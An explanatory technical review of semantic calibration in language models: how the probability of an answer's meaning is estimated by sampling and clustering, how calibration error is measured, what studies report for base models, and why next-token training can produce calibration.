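# Semantic calibration in base language models and its loss after instruction and reinforcement tuning

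## Probability over meanings and how its calibration is measured

A language model assigns probabilities to text. For the question "What is the capital of France?" it gives some probability to "Paris", some to "It's Paris", a little to "Rome" and tiny probabilities to a huge number of other strings. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. A model is semantically calibrated if answers with a given total probability are right that share of the time. For example, if it puts 70 percent of its probability on one meaning for each of a thousand questions, that meaning should be the right answer to about 700 of them.

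Language models are not trained for semantic calibration, in which the probability a model gives to an answer's meaning matches how often answers with that probability are correct. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found it in many models after pretraining, and found that later training often breaks it. Testing for it requires estimating the probability of a meaning from a model that produces only strings, then measuring how far such probabilities are from the observed accuracy.

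### Tokens, sampling and the stages of training

Language models write in tokens, which are pieces of words or, for many common words, the whole word. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If "It" has probability 0.5 as the first token, "'s" has 0.8 after it and "Paris" has 0.9 after that, the string "It's Paris" has probability 0.36, ignoring the token that ends the answer.

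A sampler produces text by drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it and repeating. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens those probabilities before each draw. At temperature 1 they are unchanged, so over many samples each string's frequency is about equal to its probability. At temperature 0.5, a 0.7 to 0.3 split between two tokens becomes 0.84 to 0.16. Counts of answers sampled at that setting would therefore overstate the model's confidence.

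A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token. This pretraining minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Post-training is all later training, and there are three main kinds.

- Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues with the same log loss on example answers to requests.
- Preference optimization pushes the model toward answers that people or a reward model prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the model earns a reward for its answers, usually from a second model that imitates human ratings. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
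- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the model when a checker finds its final answer correct, as it can for a sum or a short fact.

### The probability of a meaning

When the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the probability of that token is the probability of the answer. An open-ended answer can be phrased in several ways, so its probability is spread over several strings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The most likely string has a probability of only 0.5, although the two strings that name Paris have a total probability of 0.9. A model that spread the same 0.9 over more phrasings would assign less to the string "Paris" but be just as confident in the city.

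The remedy is to group the strings. A semantic class is a set of answers to one question that mean the same thing, and a collapsing function is the procedure that assigns each generated text to its class. Class mass is the total probability of all the strings in a class:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z \,:\, B_x(z) = k} p(z \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question together with the rest of the prompt, $z$ runs over all possible answer strings, $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the string $z$, and $B_x$ is the collapsing function. In the example the class "Paris" has mass 0.9. The semantic confidence of the model on the question is the mass of its most probable class:

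$$C(x) = \max_k \, \pi_x(k)$$

The sum is infeasible to compute exactly because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Researchers can instead sample many answers to the same question at temperature 1 and use the share that falls into a class as an estimate of its mass. This method needs no access to the model's internal probabilities.

Kuhn and colleagues introduced clustering by meaning as a way to flag answers that may be wrong. They took two answers to mean the same when each entails the other, read in the context of the question. "Paris" alone entails nothing, but as a reply to the question it is equivalent to the full sentence. A small classifier trained to recognise entailment made the comparisons. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, applied the idea to what they call confabulations,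 wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Both studies tested whether a wide spread over meanings predicts mistakes. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, applied a stricter test, whether the probabilities match how often the answers are correct. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their semantic confidence is essentially the same as one of the measures in that work.

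### The measuring procedure

Nakkiran and colleagues used four question sets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia), and SimpleQA (factual questions that its makers selected to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). They took 10,000 random questions from each set, or the whole set if it was smaller, and treated every question the same way.

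The prompt opens with five example questions and their answers. A base model continues text and has not been trained to follow requests, so examples rather than instructions show it that an answer should come next and in what form. The experiments use three styles of answer. In the "concise" style, the example answers are single words, phrases or numbers. In the "sentence" style, they are complete sentences, whose structure the researchers deliberately varied so that the model would phrase the same answer in different ways. In the third style, used only for the mathematics questions, the model writes out its reasoning before the answer (chain of thought).

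The model then answers the question 50 times at temperature 1, and the collapsing function sorts the 50 texts into classes. For mathematics this is mostly string matching. A search pattern picks out the final answer, and a normalising step removes differences in spacing, capitalisation and notation. When the answer is a full sentence, another language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, first extracts the number. Answers that are identical strings after these steps belong to the same class.

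Grouping trivia answers takes more judgement, since "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" are different strings for the same city. The researchers first reduce each text to a short answer. When the text is a whole sentence, Qwen3-14B-Instruct does this, with instructions to write numbers as digits, expand abbreviations and keep the meaning unchanged even if it is wrong. The same model then receives the question and two answers and replies "Yes" or "No" to whether the answers agree. These replies determine the classes.

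The most frequent class is the model's answer, and its frequency is the estimate of semantic confidence. The answer scores 1 if the class matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Each question therefore yields a confidence and a score, such as 0.70 and 1.

The score is for the most common answer among the samples, which can be right far more often than a single sample is. Suppose that on every question 40 percent of the samples give the right answer and the other 60 percent are scattered over many wrong ones. The most common answer is then always right, so by this procedure the model is badly underconfident, with confidence 0.40 and accuracy 1.

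### From pairs to a calibration error

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, explain calibration with a weather forecast: among the days with a forecast of a 10 percent chance of rain, it rains on exactly 10 percent. For semantic confidence the condition reads

$$\Pr(\text{top class correct} \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every value } c \text{ that occurs.}$$

If 35 of the 50 samples for a question mean "Paris", 10 mean "Rome" and 5 mean "Berlin", the semantic confidence is 35/50, or 0.70. Calibration can't be judged from this question alone, because "Paris" is either right or wrong. Across ten questions with the same confidence, the model is calibrated on these ten if seven of its top answers are right, overconfident by 0.20 if five are right, and underconfident by 0.20 if nine are right. Ten questions are too few to establish whether the model is calibrated in general, which is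 one reason to test on thousands. A model whose long-run accuracy is exactly 0.70 gets five or fewer out of ten right about 15 percent of the time.

Over a full set of questions the confidences differ, and the expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps. The usual version sorts questions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there:

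$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \, \bigl| \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \bigr|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ questions fall in bin $b$. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, use ten bins of equal width, a common choice. Suppose ten questions have confidence 0.70 with five right, and ten more have confidence 0.90 with nine right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, each bin holds half the questions, and the ECE is 0.10. The absolute value keeps overconfidence in one bin from cancelling underconfidence in another. Inside a bin the two do cancel.

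A reliability diagram plots a model's accuracy against its confidence. The curve lies on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and falls below it where the model is overconfident.

A known defect of the ECE is that tiny changes in confidence can change it a lot. A model that has confidence 0.5 on every question and answers half of them correctly has an ECE of 0. If its confidence rises by 0.001 on every question it gets right and falls by 0.001 on every question it gets wrong, the ECE computed separately at each confidence value jumps to about 0.5. With bins, the result depends on where their edges lie. An edge at 0.5 separates the two groups and produces the same jump, while a bin from 0.45 to 0.55 keeps the ECE close to 0.

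The smooth calibration error (smECE) of Błasiok and Nakkiran has no bins. For each question $i$ it takes the residual $y_i - c_i$, the score minus the confidence, and averages residuals over neighbouring confidence values with a bell-shaped weight, or kernel, $K_\sigma$. It then adds up the absolute size of the smoothed result:

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left| \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(y_i - c_i) \right| dt$$

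The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how far the averaging reaches. In the example with the shift of 0.001, positive and negative residuals are very close together, and a bandwidth of 0.05 gives an error below 0.01. Błasiok and Nakkiran give a rule that picks the bandwidth from the data. Nakkiran and colleagues instead fixed it at 0.05 in their study of language models. This makes the result behave much like an ECE with bins of that width, but the mathematical guarantees are slightly weaker. At any bandwidth, smECE is no larger than the exact, unbinned ECE.

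### What a small calibration error leaves open

Calibration is a property of a model, a prompt format and a set of questions together. Suppose a model answers ten geography questions and ten history questions, each with confidence 0.70, and gets nine of the geography questions and five of the history questions right. It is perfectly calibrated over all twenty, since it got 14 right, but it is underconfident on geography and overconfident on history. Nakkiran and colleagues computed the error separately for each of their four question sets, so errors in one set could not cancel errors in another, though they could still cancel within a set.

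Calibration also doesn't require confidence to be informative. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and for every question exactly 30 of the 50 samples fall in the top class. Its confidence is always 0.60 and its accuracy is 0.60, so its calibration error is 0, but its confidence can't be used to tell hard questions from easy ones. Similarly, a weather service that forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but its forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

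The constant model lacks discrimination. The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant model scores 0.5, the same as guessing. A model can also discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated. If its confidence is 0.99 on every right answer and 0.95 on every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but it is grossly overconfident if half its answers are wrong. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) observe in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that earlier work on semantic uncertainty mostly measured discrimination and neglected calibration. A high AUROC in that work is therefore not evidence of semantic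 calibration.

The definition also covers only the top class. A model could be right 70 percent of the time at confidence 0.70 and still divide the remaining 0.30 among the other answers in a way unrelated to how likely each is to be correct. Full calibration would cover every class, but Nakkiran and colleagues point out that it is computationally intractable even to estimate when there are many possible answers.

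Semantic confidence measures how much a model's sampled answers agree in meaning. Wang and colleagues note that a model can have a confidence of 1 and be wrong on every sample. A widespread misconception in the training text can cause this, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method cannot detect such consistent errors. Agreement is evidence of correctness only where the model is calibrated, which needs to be measured for each kind of question.

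### Other quantities that go by the name of confidence

The literature also calls several other numbers a model's "confidence". They can differ widely on the same question, and a finding about one does not apply to the others.

Average token probability is computed from a single string. Long strings have low probabilities because they multiply many factors, so researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. A sentence of five tokens with probability 0.8 each has a string probability of 0.33 and an average token probability of 0.8. Neither is the probability of the sentence's meaning. The average reflects how probable the tokens were in that particular wording, and Kuhn and colleagues remark that using it works in experiments but has little theoretical justification. Sums of these averages are not probabilities because they can exceed 1, so Farquhar and colleagues,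 who use them in one version of their method, have to rescale the class totals.

Stated confidence is the confidence a model writes in its output, for instance "Confidence: 80%", so it can vary from sample to sample. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, examined a Llama model trained to state its confidence and found that it gave different scores to answers with the same meaning. Wang and colleagues compared stated confidence with class frequency on five commercial models and three sets of questions, with 50 samples per question. Class frequency had the lower calibration error in 12 of the 15 combinations. One exception was Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA, where the average frequency of its top class was 0.84 but only 48 percent of its answers were right. Its stated confidence was closer to its actual accuracy. All five models are post-trained, so the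 comparison gives no information about base models.

Some measures combine sampling with stated confidence. *Weighted consistency*, a measure in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), counts each sampled answer in proportion to the model's stated confidence in it.

P(True) measures confidence by asking the model to judge an answer. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues describe, the prompt lists several sampled answers, singles out one and asks whether it is true or false. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to the token for "True". Class mass is instead the probability that the model gives the answer in the first place, so the two can differ. For example, a model might produce "Paris" in half its samples but assign 0.95 to "True" when asked to judge that answer.

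Semantic entropy starts from the same classes as semantic confidence but summarises them differently. It measures how widely the mass spreads over all of them:

$$H(x) = -\sum_k \pi_x(k) \, \ln \pi_x(k)$$

The entropy is 0 when all the probability mass is on one class, and it rises as the mass spreads. In the example with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", grouping the two wordings of Paris lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues also define a discrete version that uses the number of samples in each class instead of token probabilities, so it works on models that return only text.

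Entropy has no upper limit, so it must be converted before it can be compared with an accuracy. Yu and colleagues use $\exp(-H)$, which lies between 0 and 1, and apply the term "semantic calibration" to this number. For the masses 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the Paris example, the entropy is 0.80 and $\exp(-H)$ is about 0.45, while the top class mass is 0.70. If a thousand questions all had these masses, the share the top answer got right could not be both 45 and 70 percent, so at most one of the two numbers could be calibrated.

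The entropy score $\exp(-H)$ is never larger than the top class mass, and the two are equal only when every class with any mass has the same amount. Calibration requires average confidence to equal average accuracy, so both scores can be calibrated for the same answers only if they are equal on every question. The entropy score also depends on how the remaining mass is divided. With 0.70 on the top class, it is 0.54 if a single other class has the remaining 0.30, but 0.20 if thirty classes have 0.01 each. ECEs computed from the two scores therefore measure different things, even when both papers call them semantic.

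### Errors in the measurement itself

Grouping the answers is the first step that can go wrong. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model was asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The clustering put the full date and the bare year in separate classes, so the method flagged the model as uncertain although its answers did not conflict. Suppose that 20 of 50 samples give the full date, 15 the bare year, and 15 some other year. The model's confidence is then 0.40 if the first two groups are kept separate and 0.70 if they are merged. If the answer scores as correct either way, too fine a grouping makes the model look underconfident.

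A grouping can also be too coarse. If the collapsing function puts every possible answer into one class, any model has a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 1, so it is perfectly calibrated whatever it answers. A low calibration error therefore means little unless the collapsing function is known. Nakkiran and colleagues define calibration relative to a stated collapsing function, so a model may be calibrated under one function and miscalibrated under another.

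Some grouping conventions are debatable. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a grouping prompt that instructs the judge to ignore expressions of doubt, so "I think it's Jupiter" counts as "Jupiter". This is sensible if the aim is to group answers by content, but a hesitant answer then adds as much to its class's probability mass as one stated without doubt.

Judges can also be inconsistent. A judge might accept "October 1998" as equivalent to both "1998" and "1 October 1998", but not accept those two as equivalent to each other. In the procedure that Yu and colleagues follow, each new answer joins the first class whose first member the judge accepts as equivalent, so the number of classes can depend on the order of the samples. The three dates form one class if "October 1998" comes first, but two if "1998" does. Each judge's error rate has to be checked separately by hand. When Kuhn and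 colleagues labelled 300 generated answers themselves, their entailment classifier was right on 92.7 percent for TriviaQA and 95.5 percent for CoQA, a set of questions about given passages.

Random variation also adds error, even when the grouping is perfect. If a class has a true probability of 0.70, the estimate from 50 samples has a standard error of about 0.065, so estimates between 0.57 and 0.83 are not unusual. These errors average out over many questions if the class is chosen in advance. But the most frequent class is chosen from the same samples used to estimate its probability. A class is more likely to be chosen when it is overrepresented in those samples, so its estimate tends to be too high.

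Suppose a model divides its probability equally between two answers, so its true semantic confidence is 0.50. In 50 samples, the split is seldom exactly 25 to 25, and the more frequent answer always appears at least 25 times. Its share averages about 0.56, which overestimates the true confidence. With only ten samples, the average would be about 0.62. Wang and colleagues identify this bias as a case of the winner's curse and derive it from Jensen's inequality, by which the expected value of a maximum is at least the maximum of the expected values. The bias is largest when the two leading classes are close, shrinks as the number of samples grows, and nearly disappears when one class is far ahead.

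The proposed remedy is to choose the answer using half of the samples and measure its frequency in the other half. When two answers are equally probable, this correctly gives 0.50 on average. However, it introduces the opposite error, an underestimate, because the answer chosen from fewer samples may not be the most probable one. With true probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 and 25 samples for the choice, the less probable answer wins about 31 percent of the time, and the estimate averages about 0.52 when the true semantic confidence is 0.55.

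In Wang and colleagues' comparison of commercial models, the ordinary estimate gave a higher ECE than the split one in all 15 combinations, by 0.006 to 0.020. These differences are small next to the models' errors of 0.17 to 0.69, but they would be a noticeable part of an error of a few hundredths. Nakkiran and colleagues use the same 50 samples to choose an answer and to measure its confidence, so their confidences have the upward bias. This bias makes a calibrated model look slightly overconfident and an underconfident model look slightly less underconfident.

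## What has been measured in base models

### Multiple-choice questions

Researchers first found good calibration in pretrained models on multiple-choice questions. The prompt labels the possible answers with letters, and the model's probabilities for the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" are its confidence in the four answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that larger models are well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice and true/false questions, provided the questions are in the right format.

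A multiple-choice letter is a single token, and pretraining scores the probability of every next token directly. An open-ended answer usually has several tokens, and calibrated token probabilities don't guarantee calibrated answers. Suppose that on each of 100 questions a model favours a two-token answer and gives each token a probability of 0.5. The first token is correct on 40 questions, and the second is also correct on 30 of those 40. The model is therefore right on 70 of 140 token predictions (100 first tokens and 40 second tokens), which matches the probability of 0.5. But the whole answer has a probability of 0.25 and is right on 30 of the 100 questions.

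A multiple-choice prompt already contains the right answer, so the model only has to pick it out. An answer to an open-ended question can be worded in many ways, so the probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. Good calibration over answer letters therefore did not show whether the probabilities of freely worded answers are also calibrated.

### Open-ended questions

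Nakkiran and colleagues (ICLR 2026) ran more than 650 evaluations, each combining one model, one answer style and one of the four question sets. The models come from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families and have between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Twenty-eight of them are base models. With two styles of direct answer (a word or phrase, or a full sentence) and four question sets, there are up to 224 evaluations of base models answering without reasoning first.

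Nearly all of these tests showed good calibration, with reliability curves close to the diagonal. This was true of trivia and of mathematics, and even of models with less than a billion parameters. The results for three Qwen3 base models on OpenMathInstruct-2, the set of mostly competition-level problems, give an idea of the size of the errors (smECE):

| Base model | Word or number | Full sentence |
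|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 |

An error of 0.02 means that confidence and accuracy differ by about two percentage points on average. Some of this is noise, since even a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have an error of about 0.008 on 10,000 questions. Another part may come from using the same samples to select the top class and to measure its confidence, which inflates the confidence. A model that gave the same answer in all 50 samples for each question and was right on 20 percent of the questions would have an error of 0.80.

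The smoothing can also hide some miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues quote a result that the average distance from the model's confidences to the nearest perfectly calibrated ones is at most the smECE plus the bandwidth. With an smECE of 0.02 and their bandwidth of 0.05, that distance is at most 0.07.

The sentence style is the harder test of calibration over meanings, because any single string is far less probable than the meaning it expresses. The base models were still well calibrated in both styles, although their confidence on a given question may differ between the two.

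When asked for one-word answers to mathematics questions, some models, especially those of the Qwen family, wrote out their reasoning anyway. The researchers discarded any such response with more than 15 characters before the first line break, so the confidences for this style describe only the samples that kept to the format. The exclusion matters because base models that reason first are poorly calibrated on the same questions.

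The finding also holds for each question set separately. Nakkiran and colleagues contrast the uniform results with those for image classifiers, some of which are well calibrated and others severely overconfident.

### Size and accuracy

Among base models that answer directly, larger ones were not better calibrated than smaller ones. Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error in these models. They took accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish how much data and computing power they used.

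A small model can be less accurate than a large one and still be perfectly calibrated, if its samples also disagree more. Suppose the small model gets 20 percent of the questions right and its most common answer makes up 20 percent of the samples on average, while the large model gets 80 percent right and its most common answer makes up 80 percent on average. Both can be perfectly calibrated.

Accuracy and calibration error can be correlated for a purely arithmetical reason, but the base models' errors are far too small for it to matter. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so a model's overconfidence cannot exceed 1 minus its accuracy. A model that is right 20 percent of the time can be overconfident by up to 0.80, but one that is right 90 percent of the time by at most 0.10. Among badly overconfident models, the more accurate ones therefore tend to have lower calibration errors.

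Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, including that of Kadavath and colleagues, did find better calibration in larger base models. The two results concern different probabilities, so both can be right. A multiple-choice prompt also requires the model to connect each letter with its option. Small models may do this badly even when their probabilities for freely worded answers are calibrated, which could explain the difference.

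### Rewording the question

Three further studies examined base models using measures other than class mass. They are relevant to how far the main result extends, but they do not replicate it.

Class mass groups answers by meaning, but it is specific to one exact prompt. A model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 under one wording of a question and 0.5 under another. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mapping from Meaning* with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using both the base model and the chat model that its developers made from it by post-training. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. For each question they drew 12 answers, either all from one wording or divided equally among two, three, four or six paraphrases.

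To measure how much the answers vary, they turned each answer into a point in a space where similar answers are close together. The total variance of the points has two parts:

$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{between}} + U_{\text{within}}$$

$U_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between the average answers to different wordings, and the rest of $U_{\text{total}}$ is the variance among answers to the same wording. The ratio $U_{\text{between}} / U_{\text{total}}$ estimates the share of the variation that comes from rewording. It is above zero even for a model whose answers don't depend on wording, because the averages of small samples differ by chance. Cox and colleagues put this baseline at about 17 percent for six samples per wording.

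| | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation from rewording (two wordings) | 34% | 38% | 26% | 32% |
| AUROC, one wording | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| AUROC, six wordings | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

Rewording changed the base model's answers less than the chat model's, but the base model was still well above the baseline, so its answers also depended on the wording. The difference between the two models nearly disappears when the 12 samples cover six wordings, with shares on TriviaQA of 52.8 and 53.5 percent against a baseline of 50.

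Sampling across six wordings instead of one raised the chat model's AUROC by 0.044 on TriviaQA and 0.050 on Natural Questions. The base model gained only 0.006 and 0.001, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Cox and colleagues' evidence does not establish their conclusion that the base model is well calibrated on individual wordings, because AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, not calibration. They also sampled the Llama models at a temperature of 0.6, which makes a model look more confident than it is.

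The study is better evidence about the stability of a model's confidence than about its calibration. Calibration is an average over many questions, so a model can be calibrated even if its confidence depends somewhat on wording. For example, it can be right 90 percent of the time where its confidence is 0.9 and 50 percent of the time where it is 0.5, even if a paraphrase would move a question from one group to the other. However, its confidence then partly reflects the phrasing of the question and not only its content.

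### Long text

The questions in the main study have short answers. In longer text, base models have a systematic error. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared the log loss of a model on human text with its entropy, which is the average negative log probability of text that the model itself generates. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

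$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \hat{p}}\bigl[-\log \hat{p}(\hat{y})\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\bigl[-\log \hat{p}(y)\bigr]$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the model's distribution over texts and $p^*$ is the distribution of human text. The left side is the loss the model would have if its own probabilities were the true ones, and the right side is its actual loss. Comparing them is like comparing confidence with accuracy, but it doesn't require judging whether a text is correct.

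Cao and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a computer program, plus any accompanying writing prompt or programming problem, and continued the text. Samples were at most 1,024 tokens long. As the text went on, the log loss on the human originals stayed level or fell slightly, but the entropy of the generated text kept rising. By this measure, base models are underconfident in long text. They give too much probability to unlikely continuations, and the text becomes less coherent.

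The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. The model is trained to predict each token from human text, but when generating, it predicts from its own earlier tokens. If one of these is odd, the context no longer resembles the training text, the next predictions become less certain, and further odd tokens become more likely. Even for a model very close to the true distribution, the theoretical limit on the gap at a given token grows with the square root of the number of tokens before it.

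Increasing model size barely reduces the error on prose. Cao and colleagues fitted power laws to the error and found exponents of about −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code. Doubling a model's size therefore lowers the error by about 3 percent on prose and 19 percent on code.

They explain the difference with a simple model of rare tokens. They assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, and that generation goes wrong whenever it produces a token that occurred only once in training. With $m$ training tokens, the probability of this at each step is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. Prose has an $\alpha$ close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely reduces the probability. Code has an $\alpha$ of about 1.5, which gives an exponent of about −1/3, so the probability falls faster with more data.

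These results are compatible with good semantic calibration on short answers, because an answer such as "It's Paris" ends before much error can build up. However, they are a reason not to assume good calibration on answers several paragraphs long.

### Languages other than English

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, measured three base models on two translated multiple-choice tests. GlobalMMLU has four options per question and covers 42 languages, while MMLU-ProX has up to ten options and covers 29. They report these average calibration errors (ECE):

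| Base model | GlobalMMLU | MMLU-ProX |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.040 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.150 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.143 |

The averages for MMLU-ProX do not fit the results for individual languages. Gemma's average error is 0.040, for example, but its error is between 0.056 and 0.130 in at least a dozen of the 29 languages. The individual results are still informative about Llama, whose error ranges from about 0.13 to 0.30 across at least a dozen languages. In Swahili, its error is 0.27 and its accuracy is 0.11, barely better than guessing among ten options. Most of that error must be overconfidence, because a model can't be underconfident by more than its accuracy.

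The same Llama model had an average error of only 0.023 on the four-option test, so unfamiliar languages cannot be the whole explanation. The ten-option questions are harder, and the method may also contribute. Huang and colleagues computed the perplexity of each option, which is based on the average log probability per token, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. For options longer than one token, the rescaled values differ from the probabilities the model gives to the options.

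These tests do not measure class mass, the total probability a model gives to answers with the same meaning, so they don't contradict the results on open-ended questions. They do show that not every base model is calibrated on every question, but they don't establish how well semantic calibration holds outside English.

### Question sets and common misconceptions

Nakkiran and colleagues used only four question sets, which they list as a limitation. They chose the sets to cover different subjects and levels of difficulty, and don't expect the results to depend much on which sets they used.

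They do not expect base models to be well calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions. Pretraining fits a model to the answers that occur in text, whether or not they are true. A model can be expected to be well calibrated on a question set only if the reference answers resemble those that similar questions receive in the training text. TruthfulQA breaks this condition by design, because many people answer its questions wrongly.

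Suppose the training text contains 1,000 questions, 80 percent of writers agree on the answer to each, and the majority is right on 800 of them. A model that gives each majority answer a probability of 0.80 is calibrated on the full set. If a test includes only the 200 questions the majority gets wrong, the model's confidence is still 0.80 but its accuracy is 0.

Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be poorly calibrated on questions about common misconceptions, but they did not test this. Their SimpleQA results suggest that difficulty alone does not cause poor calibration, since base models were well calibrated on those hard questions too. When a question is hard because few texts mention the answer, a model's samples can scatter over many guesses, so its confidence is low. With a misconception, many texts repeat the same wrong answer, so the samples agree on it.

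## Why training on the next token can calibrate meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good semantic calibration of base models to pretraining, even though pretraining scores a model on one token at a time and never groups answers by meaning. They argue that the losses on single tokens add up to a loss on the whole answer. If a model's confidence in a meaning were too high or too low, a simple change to its probabilities could reduce that loss. Since pretraining works to reduce the loss, it should already have made that change.

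The adding up is exact. For a question $x$ and a reference answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$,

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

If the model gives the three tokens of "It's Paris" the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the token losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). Their sum, 1.02, is the loss on the whole string, which has a probability of 0.36. Predicting the next token and predicting the whole document are therefore the same objective, apart from the computation required, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

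### Correcting an overconfident model

Take all the questions on which a model has a semantic confidence of 0.70, and suppose that its top answer is right on only 60 percent of them. The correction is to multiply the probability of every string in the top class by 0.643 and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The factor is the ratio of the odds the model should give to the odds it does give:

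$$\frac{0.6/0.4}{0.7/0.3} \approx 0.643$$

Before rescaling, the top class drops from 0.70 to 0.45 and the other classes stay at a total of 0.30. Dividing both by their sum, 0.75, gives 0.60 and 0.40, so the confidence now equals the accuracy.

The effect on the loss depends on where the reference answer falls. Each string in the top class ends up with 6/7 of its old probability, which raises the loss by 0.154 nats on the 60 percent of questions where the top answer is right. Every other string ends up with 4/3 of its old probability, which lowers the loss by 0.288 nats on the remaining 40 percent. On average the loss falls by

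$$0.4 \times 0.288 - 0.6 \times 0.154 \approx 0.023 \text{ nats per question.}$$

The wordings within a class keep their relative probabilities, so the gain is the same whether the reference answer is "Paris" or "It's Paris". The correction uses only the fact that answers given with this confidence are wrong too often, so it doesn't require knowing which answers are right.

### The equivalence theorem

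The correction is an example of an exponential tilt, which multiplies the probability of each string $z$ by a factor $e^{\mu(z)}$ and rescales:

$$\tilde p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\, e^{\mu(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid x)\, e^{\mu(z')}}$$

Nakkiran and colleagues consider the family of tilts that treat all strings in the top class alike and depend only on the model's confidence in that class:

$$\mu(z) = \begin{cases} \tau(C(x)) & \text{if } z \text{ is in the top class} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

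Here $C(x)$ is the semantic confidence and $\tau$ is any function that assigns each confidence level a number between −1 and 1. In the example, $\tau(0.70)$ is $\ln 0.643$, or about −0.44. A model is locally loss-optimal for this family if no choice of $\tau$ would lower its expected loss. This condition is much weaker than having the lowest possible loss, since a model with very little knowledge can satisfy it.

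By the theorem, a model is perfectly semantically calibrated on a distribution of questions and reference answers if and only if it is locally loss-optimal for this family on that distribution.

The proof can look at one confidence level at a time, because $\tau$ can take a different value at each. At a level $c$ where the top answer is right with frequency $a$, a tilt of size $t$ changes the expected loss by

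$$\Delta(t) = \ln\bigl(1 - c + c\,e^{t}\bigr) - a\,t$$

The logarithm comes from the rescaling, which affects every question, and the term $a\,t$ comes from the questions whose reference answer is in the top class. The function is convex (it curves upward everywhere), and its slope at $t = 0$ is $c - a$.

- If the model is calibrated, then $a = c$ at every level. The slope at zero is 0, and since the curve bends upward, zero is its lowest point. No tilt lowers the loss.
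- If the model is miscalibrated at some levels, the slope there is not 0. A small tilt lowers the loss, downward if the model is overconfident and upward if it is underconfident. The limits of −1 and 1 on $\tau$ make no difference, because a small step is enough.

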